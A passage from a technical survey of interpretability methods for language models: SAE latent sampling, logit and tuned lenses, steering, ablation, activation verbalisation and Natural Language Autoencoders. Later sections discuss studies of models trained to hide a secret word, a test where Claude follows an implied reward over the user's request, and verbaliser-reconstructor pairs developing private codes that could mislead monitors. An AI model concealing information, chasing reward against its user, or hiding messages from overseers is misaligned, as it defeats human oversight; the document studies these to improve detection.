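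2. Divide each measure into a low, a medium and a high band by percentile. The three measures together give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 groups.
3. Draw the same number of latents from each group. The paper says four, but its total of 81 per layer works out at three.

This makes it possible to compare kinds of latent, but the overall average no longer describes the SAE. Suppose one group contains 150 latents and another contains 6. Three latents from each means that a sampled latent represents 50 in the large group and 2 in the small one, so a plain average gives each latent in the small group 25 times too much weight. Weighting each group's result by its size corrects this:

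$$\text{average for the layer} = \sum_{g} \frac{N_g}{N}\, r_g$$

where $N_g$ is the number of latents in group $g$, $N$ is the total, and $r_g$ is the method's average result in that group.

Density bands also differ between studies. In *ContextBench*, a Gemma latent has low density if it is active on less than 0.1% of tokens and high density if it is active on more than 0.5%. Percentile bands instead depend on which other latents are in the sample.

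### Which latents never enter the sample

Stratified sampling can't correct for latents that the researchers left out before sampling. Using only the first 1,000 of 16,384 latents in each layer is probably harmless, since an SAE's latents are normally in no particular order.

The hand-picking of latents in *ContextBench* matters more. *ContextBench* even included a few latents because their activations had a pattern associated with high quality. The results may therefore be too favourable for someone who wants to examine an arbitrary latent, and they don't cover early layers.

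The benchmark also excludes latents that fire on fewer than 0.001% of tokens or more than 2%. In Neuronpedia's corpus of 4.7 million tokens, a latent at the lower limit fires about 47 times. Below that, the corpus maximum comes from so few examples that a ratio would mean little. But a search could be most useful for these rare latents, because the corpus shows so little of what activates them. The upper limit removes all the very common latents described above, which are especially numerous in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B.

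Choosing latents by how one method performs on them can also bias a comparison. Cardoso and colleagues had people rate prompts for 50 difficult latents. Of these, 27 came from the two fifths that were hardest for GCG, whereas an even sample would have included 20. Part of ADAPT's lead in those ratings may come from testing GCG mainly on latents where it was already known to struggle.

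## How can one show what a feature does to the model's output?

The texts that activate a feature show when it fires, but not how it affects the output. Researchers can calculate from the model's weights which tokens the feature promotes. They can also run the model with the feature amplified or removed, and compare the result with the model's normal output.

### The logit lens on a feature

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, to see what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The method multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the unembedding matrix, which the model itself uses only after the last layer. The same calculation works for a single latent. If $d$ is the latent's output direction (its column in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$), its scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary are

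$$\ell = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one vector for each token, and LN is the normalisation that the model applies to the stream before unembedding. The latent promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

Here is an invented latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6), leaving out the normalisation:

| Token | Vector in $W_U$ | Calculation | Score |
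|---|---|---|---|
| year | (3, 2) | 2.4 + 1.2 | 3.6 |
| week | (3, 1) | 2.4 + 0.6 | 3.0 |
| the | (−3, 4) | −2.4 + 2.4 | 0 |
| river | (−1, −2) | −0.8 − 1.2 | −2.0 |

The latent promotes "year" and "week" and suppresses "river". A higher activation multiplies all the scores by the same number, so the order of the list stays the same, but the effect on relative probabilities grows exponentially. An activation of 1 multiplies the probability of "year" relative to "week" by about 1.8 ($e^{0.6}$), and an activation of 5 multiplies it by about 20 ($e^{3}$).

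Feature pages show only the two ends of this list. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) looked at the scores for the whole vocabulary for latents from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A latent's scores usually form a bell curve with a few outliers. The most promoted tokens are often related words, while the most suppressed tokens often have no visible pattern.

Some latents affect far more tokens than a list of ten can show. "Partition" latents promote roughly half the vocabulary and suppress the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. To find such groups, Bloom and Lin used a test from systems biology to check whether a chosen set of tokens ranks unusually high. Judging by its page, one latent seemed to promote a space followed by two capitals, but the test indicated that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

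This test depends on having the right sets. One latent scored highly for boys' names, but it also promotes titles such as "Mr", suppresses words related to women, and seems to fire often on punctuation after "he" or "his".

### Why early layers are harder

The logit lens leaves out everything that later layers do. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer ℓ, and $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to it, the model's actual logits are

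$$W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)$$

and the lens sets the sum to zero. This matters little near the end of the model. A latent in an early layer, however, may mainly affect the output through later layers, which read its direction and write something different.

The lens can be unreliable even for a complete stream vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the lens's average predictions with the final predictions of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers because the lens consistently gave some tokens too much probability. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

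One reason is that layers represent information in different ways, so the unembedding matrix may misread an early layer. Later layers also add something that is not zero on average. The tuned lens corrects for both:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's vectors into the form that the unembedding uses, and $b_\ell$ represents the average contribution of later layers. Belrose and colleagues trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to match the model's final predictions, without changing the model. The resulting predictions were much less biased and closer to the final ones.

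Unfortunately, this improvement does not carry over to single latents. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, fixed a latent's activation at several values while the model continued 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that". They recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and counted how many of them each method had listed among its own 25:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
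|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 12.6% | 6.1% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| Tuned lens | 12.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Clamping the latent (best of three values) | 13.6% | 9.7% | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Query Lens | 15.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the tuned lens's failure to its training on full residual stream vectors, which combine many active features and differ in size and structure from a single latent's direction.

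Their own method, Query Lens, estimates what the later layers do with the direction:

$$s = W_U^{\top}\Big[\prod_{k>\ell}(I + J_k)\Big]d$$

Here $I$ leaves the direction unchanged, and $J_k$ is the derivative of what layer $k$ adds, which describes how the layer responds to a small change in its input. Keeping only $I$ in every factor recovers the logit lens, apart from the normalisation. Query Lens had a larger relative advantage in earlier layers, where the logit lens leaves out more of the $J_k$ terms.

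All these scores are far above chance, since 25 random tokens would almost never match. But even at the best average, 15.2%, fewer than four of the 25 listed tokens were among those that rose most. A promoted-token list is therefore a first guess that takes little compute, and a researcher should check it by running the model.

### Steering and ablation

Steering shows what happens when a feature is stronger than normal. For an SAE latent, a common method is clamping, which fixes its activation at a chosen value while the model writes. Templeton and colleagues put the steered and normal outputs of Claude 3 Sonnet side by side. These are three of their examples, with values given as multiples of the highest activation found for the latent:

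| Latent | Program in the prompt | Clamped to | Normal output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code errors | Adds 1 and 2 correctly | 3× | No error | An invented error message |
| Code errors | Has the misspelt variable "rihgt" | −5× | An error message | 3, as if the bug were absent |
| Addition | Multiplies 1 by 2 | 5× | 2 | 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum |

The activating texts had already suggested what these latents represent, and the steered outputs add evidence that the model can use them in this way. When the researchers added an extra command prompt after the buggy program and clamped the error latent to −5×, Claude rewrote the function without the bug, though this result was sensitive to the exact prompt.

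None of these clamped values occurs in the data, because an SAE latent of this kind can't be negative and three times the maximum is higher than anything in the corpus. The outputs therefore show what the direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the direction does on ordinary text. At 10×, the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude identify itself as the bridge, but the latent presumably never has this effect at its usual strength.

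Ablation stays closer to normal conditions. It sets the latent's activation to zero, which subtracts its contribution from the stream. In the earlier example of a token in a French recipe, the vector was (3, 5.2, 1.6) and the French latent contributed 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting that leaves (0, 1.2, 1.6), which is the cooking latent's contribution. The model then continues from the changed vector, and any change in its predictions is due to the removed part.

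Ablation only works on texts where the latent is active, and its effect may depend on the SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests latents that respond to one word and its variants, using seven combinations of model and SAE. Removing them had a statistically significant effect in 178 of 208 layers. But in the same model, removing such a latent could destroy the prediction of its word if the latent came from one family of SAEs, whereas the model could compensate almost immediately if it came from another. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the concept, since other latents may carry the same information.

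### Choosing how strongly to steer

The steered text depends heavily on the strength. Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B as it continued "She saw a". These are the results for the layer 8 "primary" latent and the layer 22 "hair" latent from the previous section:

| Strength | "Primary" latent | "Hair" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "woman in the distance" | "woman in the distance" |
| Medium | "teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "girl in the crowd, her hair a mess" |
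| High | "school" repeated, with an occasional "primary" | "hair" repeated |

At low strength neither latent had any visible effect, and at high strength both made the text incoherent. Only the hair latent had a strength at which the text was coherent and clearly about its topic. Someone who saw only the high-strength texts would think both latents were good for steering.

No single strength suits every latent, so researchers set it in different ways. Arad and colleagues looked for the best balance between how often the promoted tokens appeared and how predictable the text remained. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the strength until the model's next-token predictions had changed by a fixed amount. This makes latents easier to compare, but the same amount of change may produce text on a clear topic with one latent and nonsense with another.

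### Latents that reflect the input and latents that drive the output

The logit lens lists forms of "primary" for the layer 8 latent, but steering with the latent mostly produces "school". Later layers apparently use the latent as a sign that the current word is "primary" and predict a word that often follows it. A clear list of tokens for an early-layer latent can therefore describe what the latent detects rather than what it makes the model write.

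To separate the two roles, Arad and colleagues compare their input score (the match between lens tokens and activating tokens) with an output score. They steer strongly while the model continues "In my experience,", and find the highest-ranked of the 20 lens tokens in the model's predictions. With $p$ as that token's probability, $r$ as its rank and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

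$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. In practice, this score is close to the token's probability under steering, because even a rank of 1,000 in a vocabulary of 256,000 lowers $P$ by only 0.4%. The hair latent scores 0.81 and the primary latent scores 0.000005.

Output scores are near zero in the first half of the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and rise in the last third. Only a few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. One of these, in layer 18, fires on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its lens list, but steering with it produces "lenses", which is further down the list. So even when a latent drives the output, its top lens token may reflect what the latent fires on.

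Arad and colleagues found that selecting latents by output score improved steering. They counted the lens tokens in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. This result is partly circular, though, because the output score also measures whether steering promotes the lens tokens.

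AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, provides a more independent test. It rates whether the steered text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions, and combines the three ratings into a score of up to 2. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
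| SAE latents, run again by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a method trained on examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection raised the steering score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own run without selection. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to AxBench's published results. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent removes its concept from the average. Selection helps find latents that will steer well, but it does not help with a concept whose only latent has a low output score.

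### What a latent's weights can show without a corpus

The lens only uses the latent's output direction, but its other weights are also informative. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply them by different parts of the model:

- The encoder weights and the token embeddings show which input tokens should activate the latent.
- The output direction and the unembedding matrix show which next tokens it promotes, as in the logit lens.
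- The output direction and the next layer's attention weights show how the latent may affect which tokens attend to which.

One test for whether a latent has a clear set of tokens requires its ten highest-scoring tokens to have similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores to be concentrated on a few tokens. For promoted tokens, an average of 24.0% of the latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B met all three conditions, and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B. The share was high in the early and late layers and lower in the middle.

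Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of the layer two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's latents could pass, however clear their tokens were. The result therefore does not mean that only a quarter of latents are interpretable. Moving the thresholds changes the share of latents that pass but hardly affects the pattern across layers. A blinded judge model mostly agreed with the classification.

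In Llama 3.1 8B, unlike in Gemma, almost none of the early latents have a clear set of promoted tokens, but over half do in the final layer. The share of latents with a clear set of input tokens is very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third. Gemma uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them, which probably explains why its early latents seem to promote tokens that they detect. Llama uses separate matrices, so it is easier to tell whether a latent detects a token or promotes it.

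Liu and Deng then checked their predictions by ablation. They removed latents with clear promoted tokens and compared each with another latent that fired at the same place and had an output direction of similar size. Removing a latent with clear promoted tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison latents.

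The attention weights showed effects that a list of tokens cannot. Some latents make a token attend mainly to a few kinds of earlier token, while others make later tokens attend to the token they fire on. Removing latents of the first type changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing comparison latents, and removing those of the second type by at least 9 times as much. In Gemma, latents without a clear set of tokens tended to have stronger links to attention. A latent with an unreadable list of promoted tokens may therefore mainly direct information between tokens.

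### Descriptions based on the output

Language models write most feature descriptions from top-activating examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also gave the describing model either the feature's logit lens tokens or the tokens whose logits changed most when they clamped the feature on 32 short texts.

They compared the descriptions based on examples with those based on the lens for 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B:

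| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| The lens description is more general | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the study, describes a latent for which the words it fires on and the words it promotes make sense together. The latent fires on words for events, such as "Election" and "Inauguration", and promotes words such as "year" and "day". Together, these suggest phrases like "election year".

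To test whether a description captures the effect on the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Steer the model with the latent as it continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths each. This gives 12 texts.
2. Do the same with two other latents chosen at random.
3. Show a judge model the description and the three sets of texts, and have it choose the set that matches. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

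They also tested descriptions on the input side. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test:

| Basis of the description | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream latents | Gemma 2 2B, MLP latents | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream latents | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
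|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Logit lens tokens | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Tokens changed by clamping | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| One description from all three kinds of evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| The three descriptions joined together | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

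Descriptions based on examples did better on the input test, and those based on outputs usually did better on the output test. Example-based descriptions barely beat guessing on the output test for Gemma's MLP latents, but in Llama's residual stream they did better than descriptions based on the lens.

Combining the evidence helped most in Gemma's residual stream, where it scored about 10 points higher than the best single method on each test. It did not improve results on the output test for neurons. Giving the describing model all the evidence at once worked better on the input test, but the output test favoured joining three finished descriptions.

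The output test is fairly easy, because the judge only has to tell the latent apart from two random ones. If the three sets of texts are about owls, chess and tax law, the description "animals" is enough to identify the owl texts. To test whether a description is precise, the judge would need texts from closely related latents.

Output-based descriptions also do not need a corpus, so they can cover latents that never fired on one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took Gemma latents that Neuronpedia listed as "dead" and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, based on the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the residual stream latents and 9% of the MLP latents. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Some of these latents might also have fired on random tokens, but the result shows that many were not dead.

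The logit lens takes little compute for any number of latents, because one matrix multiplication gives the scores for a whole SAE. Clamping takes little compute only for a few latents, because the model must process the 32 texts (1,024 tokens in total) again for each one. For an SAE with 16,384 latents, that is about 17 million tokens, more than three times as many as in Neuronpedia's corpus run for Gemma 2 2B. However, only the layers after the SAE need to run again.

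## Can an internal vector be translated directly into words?

The logit lens can only turn a vector into a list of single tokens. Several other methods use a language model to produce phrases or whole sentences. These descriptions are easier to read, but it is harder to check whether they reflect the vector or the language model's guesses.

### Features and activations

A feature's direction stays the same across many texts, while an activation vector is the model's whole state at one token of one text. In the earlier French recipe example, a translation of the French direction should mention only French, but a translation of the token's whole vector should also mention cooking.

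A description of a feature predicts where the feature will fire, so researchers can test it on new texts. They can't test a description of an activation this way, because it is about a single token in one text.

### Inserting a vector into a prompt

One approach is to insert an activation vector into a second prompt and let the model continue. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used it to study how a model works out whom a name refers to:

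1. Run the model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and save the last token's residual stream vector after a chosen layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists three other names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the vector of "x" at the same layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. It should follow the pattern and describe whatever the inserted vector represents.

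These are excerpts from what Vicuna 13B, an open model, wrote:

| Layer of the saved vector | Description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales" |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997)" |

The vector seems to represent only Wales at first, then the title, and finally the person.

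The second prompt does not contain Diana's name, so only the vector indicates which person to describe. But the layers after the insertion can add facts the model learned in training. If the prompt is "The largest city in x" and the vector comes from "United States", the model may answer "New York City" even though the vector only identifies the country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer does not prove that the vector contained it.

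They also compared the method with linear probes on twelve tasks, such as naming a company's chief executive. The method was significantly more accurate on six and significantly less accurate on one. But the scoring favoured it, because they inserted each vector at every layer in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting texts contained the answer, while the probe gave only one answer.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such tasks require a vector at all. They gave a model the original text and the question, with no access to activations. These are the average accuracies on six of the tasks:

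| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 64% | 68% |
| A model trained to answer questions about the vectors of all tokens | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, with one vector | 38% | 27% |

These tasks therefore can't show that a method reveals anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also tested cases where the answering model had learned facts that the model under study had not. The answering model often relied on those facts, so those answers gave no evidence of what the other model had learned.

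### Comparing a vector with stored vectors

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) only retrieves existing text, so it cannot invent any. It replaces the logit lens's vocabulary with tokens in context. The researchers ran a language model on 2.99 million image captions and stored the vectors of every token at eight layers. To read a new vector, they find the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and return their tokens, along with the captions. For a patch of an image that shows a building, one match was "stories" in a caption about a "building with many stories", which makes clear that the word refers to floors rather than tales.

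The LatentLens paper tested the method on models that convert each patch of an image into a vector, which a language model then processes like a token. A patch counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of the five best matches fitted the image. Across 15 models, 68% of the patches were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for a similar comparison with the model's input embeddings. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.68).

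The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the image. Captions mostly describe visible things, so the choice of corpus may also have helped. The results may not carry over to the vectors of ordinary text.

The index for one model took about 13 hours to build and 26 gigabytes to store, but using 1% of the captions worked nearly as well. The main limitation is that LatentLens can't describe a concept missing from its corpus.

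### Training a model to describe latents

The direction of an SAE latent is an unusual input for a language model, because it represents one feature without the rest of the state. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, therefore trained models to describe such directions. They add the latent's direction to several token vectors in a fixed prompt:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v}$$

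Here $h_s$ is the vector of token $s$, $\hat{v}$ is the latent's direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the token vectors, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. The layers after this point learn to describe the latent. The training descriptions come from Neuronpedia, after a judge model removed those poorly supported by the latent's top-activating examples.

The best model, based on Gemma 3 27B, was trained on 48,000 latents from layer 16. On 1,000 new latents from the same SAE, its descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's 52.3% of the time. Without this training, Gemma's descriptions agreed only 1.6% of the time, so it could hardly describe these directions. Training on only 1,500 latents raised agreement to 36.4%. The trained model also worked on another SAE for the same layer.

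Once trained, the model can describe a latent without a run over a corpus. But its training descriptions were based on activating texts, so it may have learned to predict what someone would write after reading those texts, including any mistakes. Measuring its agreement with Neuronpedia cannot reveal such mistakes. In a few selected cases, the trained model's description seems better than Neuronpedia's. For a latent that always peaks on "forever", Neuronpedia's description is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's is "forever".

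With 12,000 training latents, agreement fell from 48.1% in layer 16 to 24.5% in layer 53. Meng and colleagues suggest this is because fewer layers remain to process the direction. Another possible reason is that late latents often promote different words from those that activate them. The model receives only the output direction, while the reference descriptions describe the activating texts.

The model can also describe combinations. When the researchers inserted the directions for "river names and descriptions" and "overflowing" together, it wrote "river overflow".

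In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) independently developed a similar method that also uses the latent's activations as feedback on the descriptions. This gives the model a training signal that doesn't depend on imitating existing descriptions.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that learns to describe activations without correct descriptions to copy. A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

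- The verbaliser receives an activation vector in place of one token of a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short passages about the vector, with fewer than 500 tokens in total.
- The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to produce the original vector. It has the model's layers up to the one that the vector came from, followed by a learned linear map.

The English text takes the place of an SAE's list of latent activations.

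Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the activation vector scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbaliser's text and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. Each round works like this:

1. Collect activation vectors from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each vector.
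3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, and measure the error.
4. Update the verbaliser so that descriptions with lower errors become more likely. This requires reinforcement learning, because no gradient can pass through the choice of words.
5. Update the reconstructor by ordinary regression, so that its output for each description moves closer to the original vector.

If four descriptions of one vector have errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, the average is 0.30, so the first two become more likely and the last becomes less likely.

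When training started from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received such a vector as a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each token. They asked Claude to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to this style, so NLA descriptions may sound like reports of thoughts partly because Claude's summaries did.

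The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. It was 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. Up to 40% of the variance is therefore missing, and anything the model represents there may not appear in the description.

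NLAs take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors. The verbaliser may need to write about half a million tokens to describe every token of a 1,000-token text.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in five settings where they knew some of the information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, sometimes only slightly. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show progress during training, but not that NLAs reveal more than the text does. NLAs have also helped in audits of models, which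 a later section covers.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a harder test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the era of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text. This suggests that the activations contain conclusions that Qwen does not state when asked. However, the verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is also a language model and could have drawn some of these conclusions itself.

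Researchers can also add a concept's direction to an activation and check whether the description mentions the concept. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts, adding their directions to Qwen's activations at layer 12. Their standard NLA, which reads layer 24, often missed the concepts. An NLA that received 28 layers at once mentioned them more often.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA, whose descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Such a difference is closer to a feature than a full activation is, because the subtraction removes much of what the two states share.

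### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrote that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source that does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading NLA descriptions for repeated themes and checking important conclusions with another method.

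A reader can check these claims against the text. Claims about what the model believes or plans are much harder to check, and no one knows whether they have a similar error rate.

### Does good reconstruction show that a description is true?

If a reconstructor can closely recover a vector from a text description, the description contains enough information for that reconstructor to identify the vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this does not make the description a true account of what the vector does. They imagine a description with two claims: that the state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the vector. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction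 score only insofar as the new words changed the reconstruction.

Even a plain factual error may have very little effect. Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first is large when the text is about Korean history, and the second is 1 if the text is about King Jungjong and −1 if it is about King Sejong. The true vector is (10, 1).

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
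| Korean history, King Jungjong | (10, 1) | 0 |
| Korean history | (10, 0) | 0.01 |
| Korean history, King Sejong | (10, −1) | 0.04 |

An unrelated vector at a right angle would have an error of 2, so naming the wrong king adds little error by comparison. A wrong guess produces four times the error of naming no king, so guessing lowers the average error whenever the verbaliser is right more than 75% of the time. Training could then favour specific claims even if nearly a quarter of them are false. This may not be why real NLAs produce false details, since reinforcement learning did not raise the rate of false claims.

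Two studies of released NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B support the general point. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor to compare descriptions. In all 320 comparisons, the NLA's description of an activation produced a closer match to it than descriptions of other activations did. But the description produced a closer match than versions with one claim changed, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is compatible with chance. The test also assumes that the NLA's own description is true. If the original claim was false, there is no reason to expect a worse match after changing it.

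Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions of internal vectors. The descriptions as a whole reconstructed the vectors well, but the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of these claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic that the vectors were known to contain. Dingeto's probes recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic, which suggests that many of the details were not in the activations.

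Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But this held only on average, and the effect was noisy, so they consider the reconstructor a weak test of any single claim.

### Private codes

A description could also mislead readers if the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code. For example, both might come to use "red" to mean that a text is about money. Minimising reconstruction error does not prevent this. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some verbalisers eventually wrote garbled text while reconstruction improved.

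Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï also found that rewriting a description without changing its meaning did little harm.

These tests can detect codes that depend on exact wording or order. They would probably miss a code in the claims themselves, because a claim that something is red survives translation into French. Dingeto found codes of this kind in all five standard training runs of a small NLA on artificial texts whose true content was known. The reconstructor relied on false claims. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of these claims but still used the true ones. The experiment shows that such codes can develop, but not that Anthropic's NLAs contain them. Replacing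 the reconstructor in the same way would be a useful test of whether they do.

### Restating the prompt

The verbaliser could also make a vector easy to reconstruct by repeating the input text. The reconstructor consists of the model's own early layers, so it could process the repeated text much as the model did. The description would then be accurate about the text but reveal nothing about what the model computed from it.

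NLA descriptions sometimes quote the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that quotation does not dominate, and that the verbaliser could not copy everything because its output is shorter than the training texts. But a short output could still summarise the input, and training on summaries alone already gave about half of the final FVE. Qwen's better answers about authors and books are stronger evidence that descriptions contain more than a copy of the input.

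### Editing a description to change the model's behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions are connected to what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested that the next line would end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two vectors. About half the time, the new line ended with "mouse" or a rhyme for it.

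In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered Claude with the resulting difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. The edit did not tell Claude to choose odd numbers, so its effect was less direct than adding the word "mouse". The result was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce Claude's original behaviour through the public version of the model.

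Šekrst and Geld accept that these vectors affect the output, but they don't accept that this shows the description identified a belief. Steering with the difference may work like a new instruction that says even numbers are penalised. Making the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation could separate these explanations. If that steered Claude equally well, the effect would come from the edited words and would be weak evidence about whether the original description was right.

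### Improving reconstruction does not always improve the description

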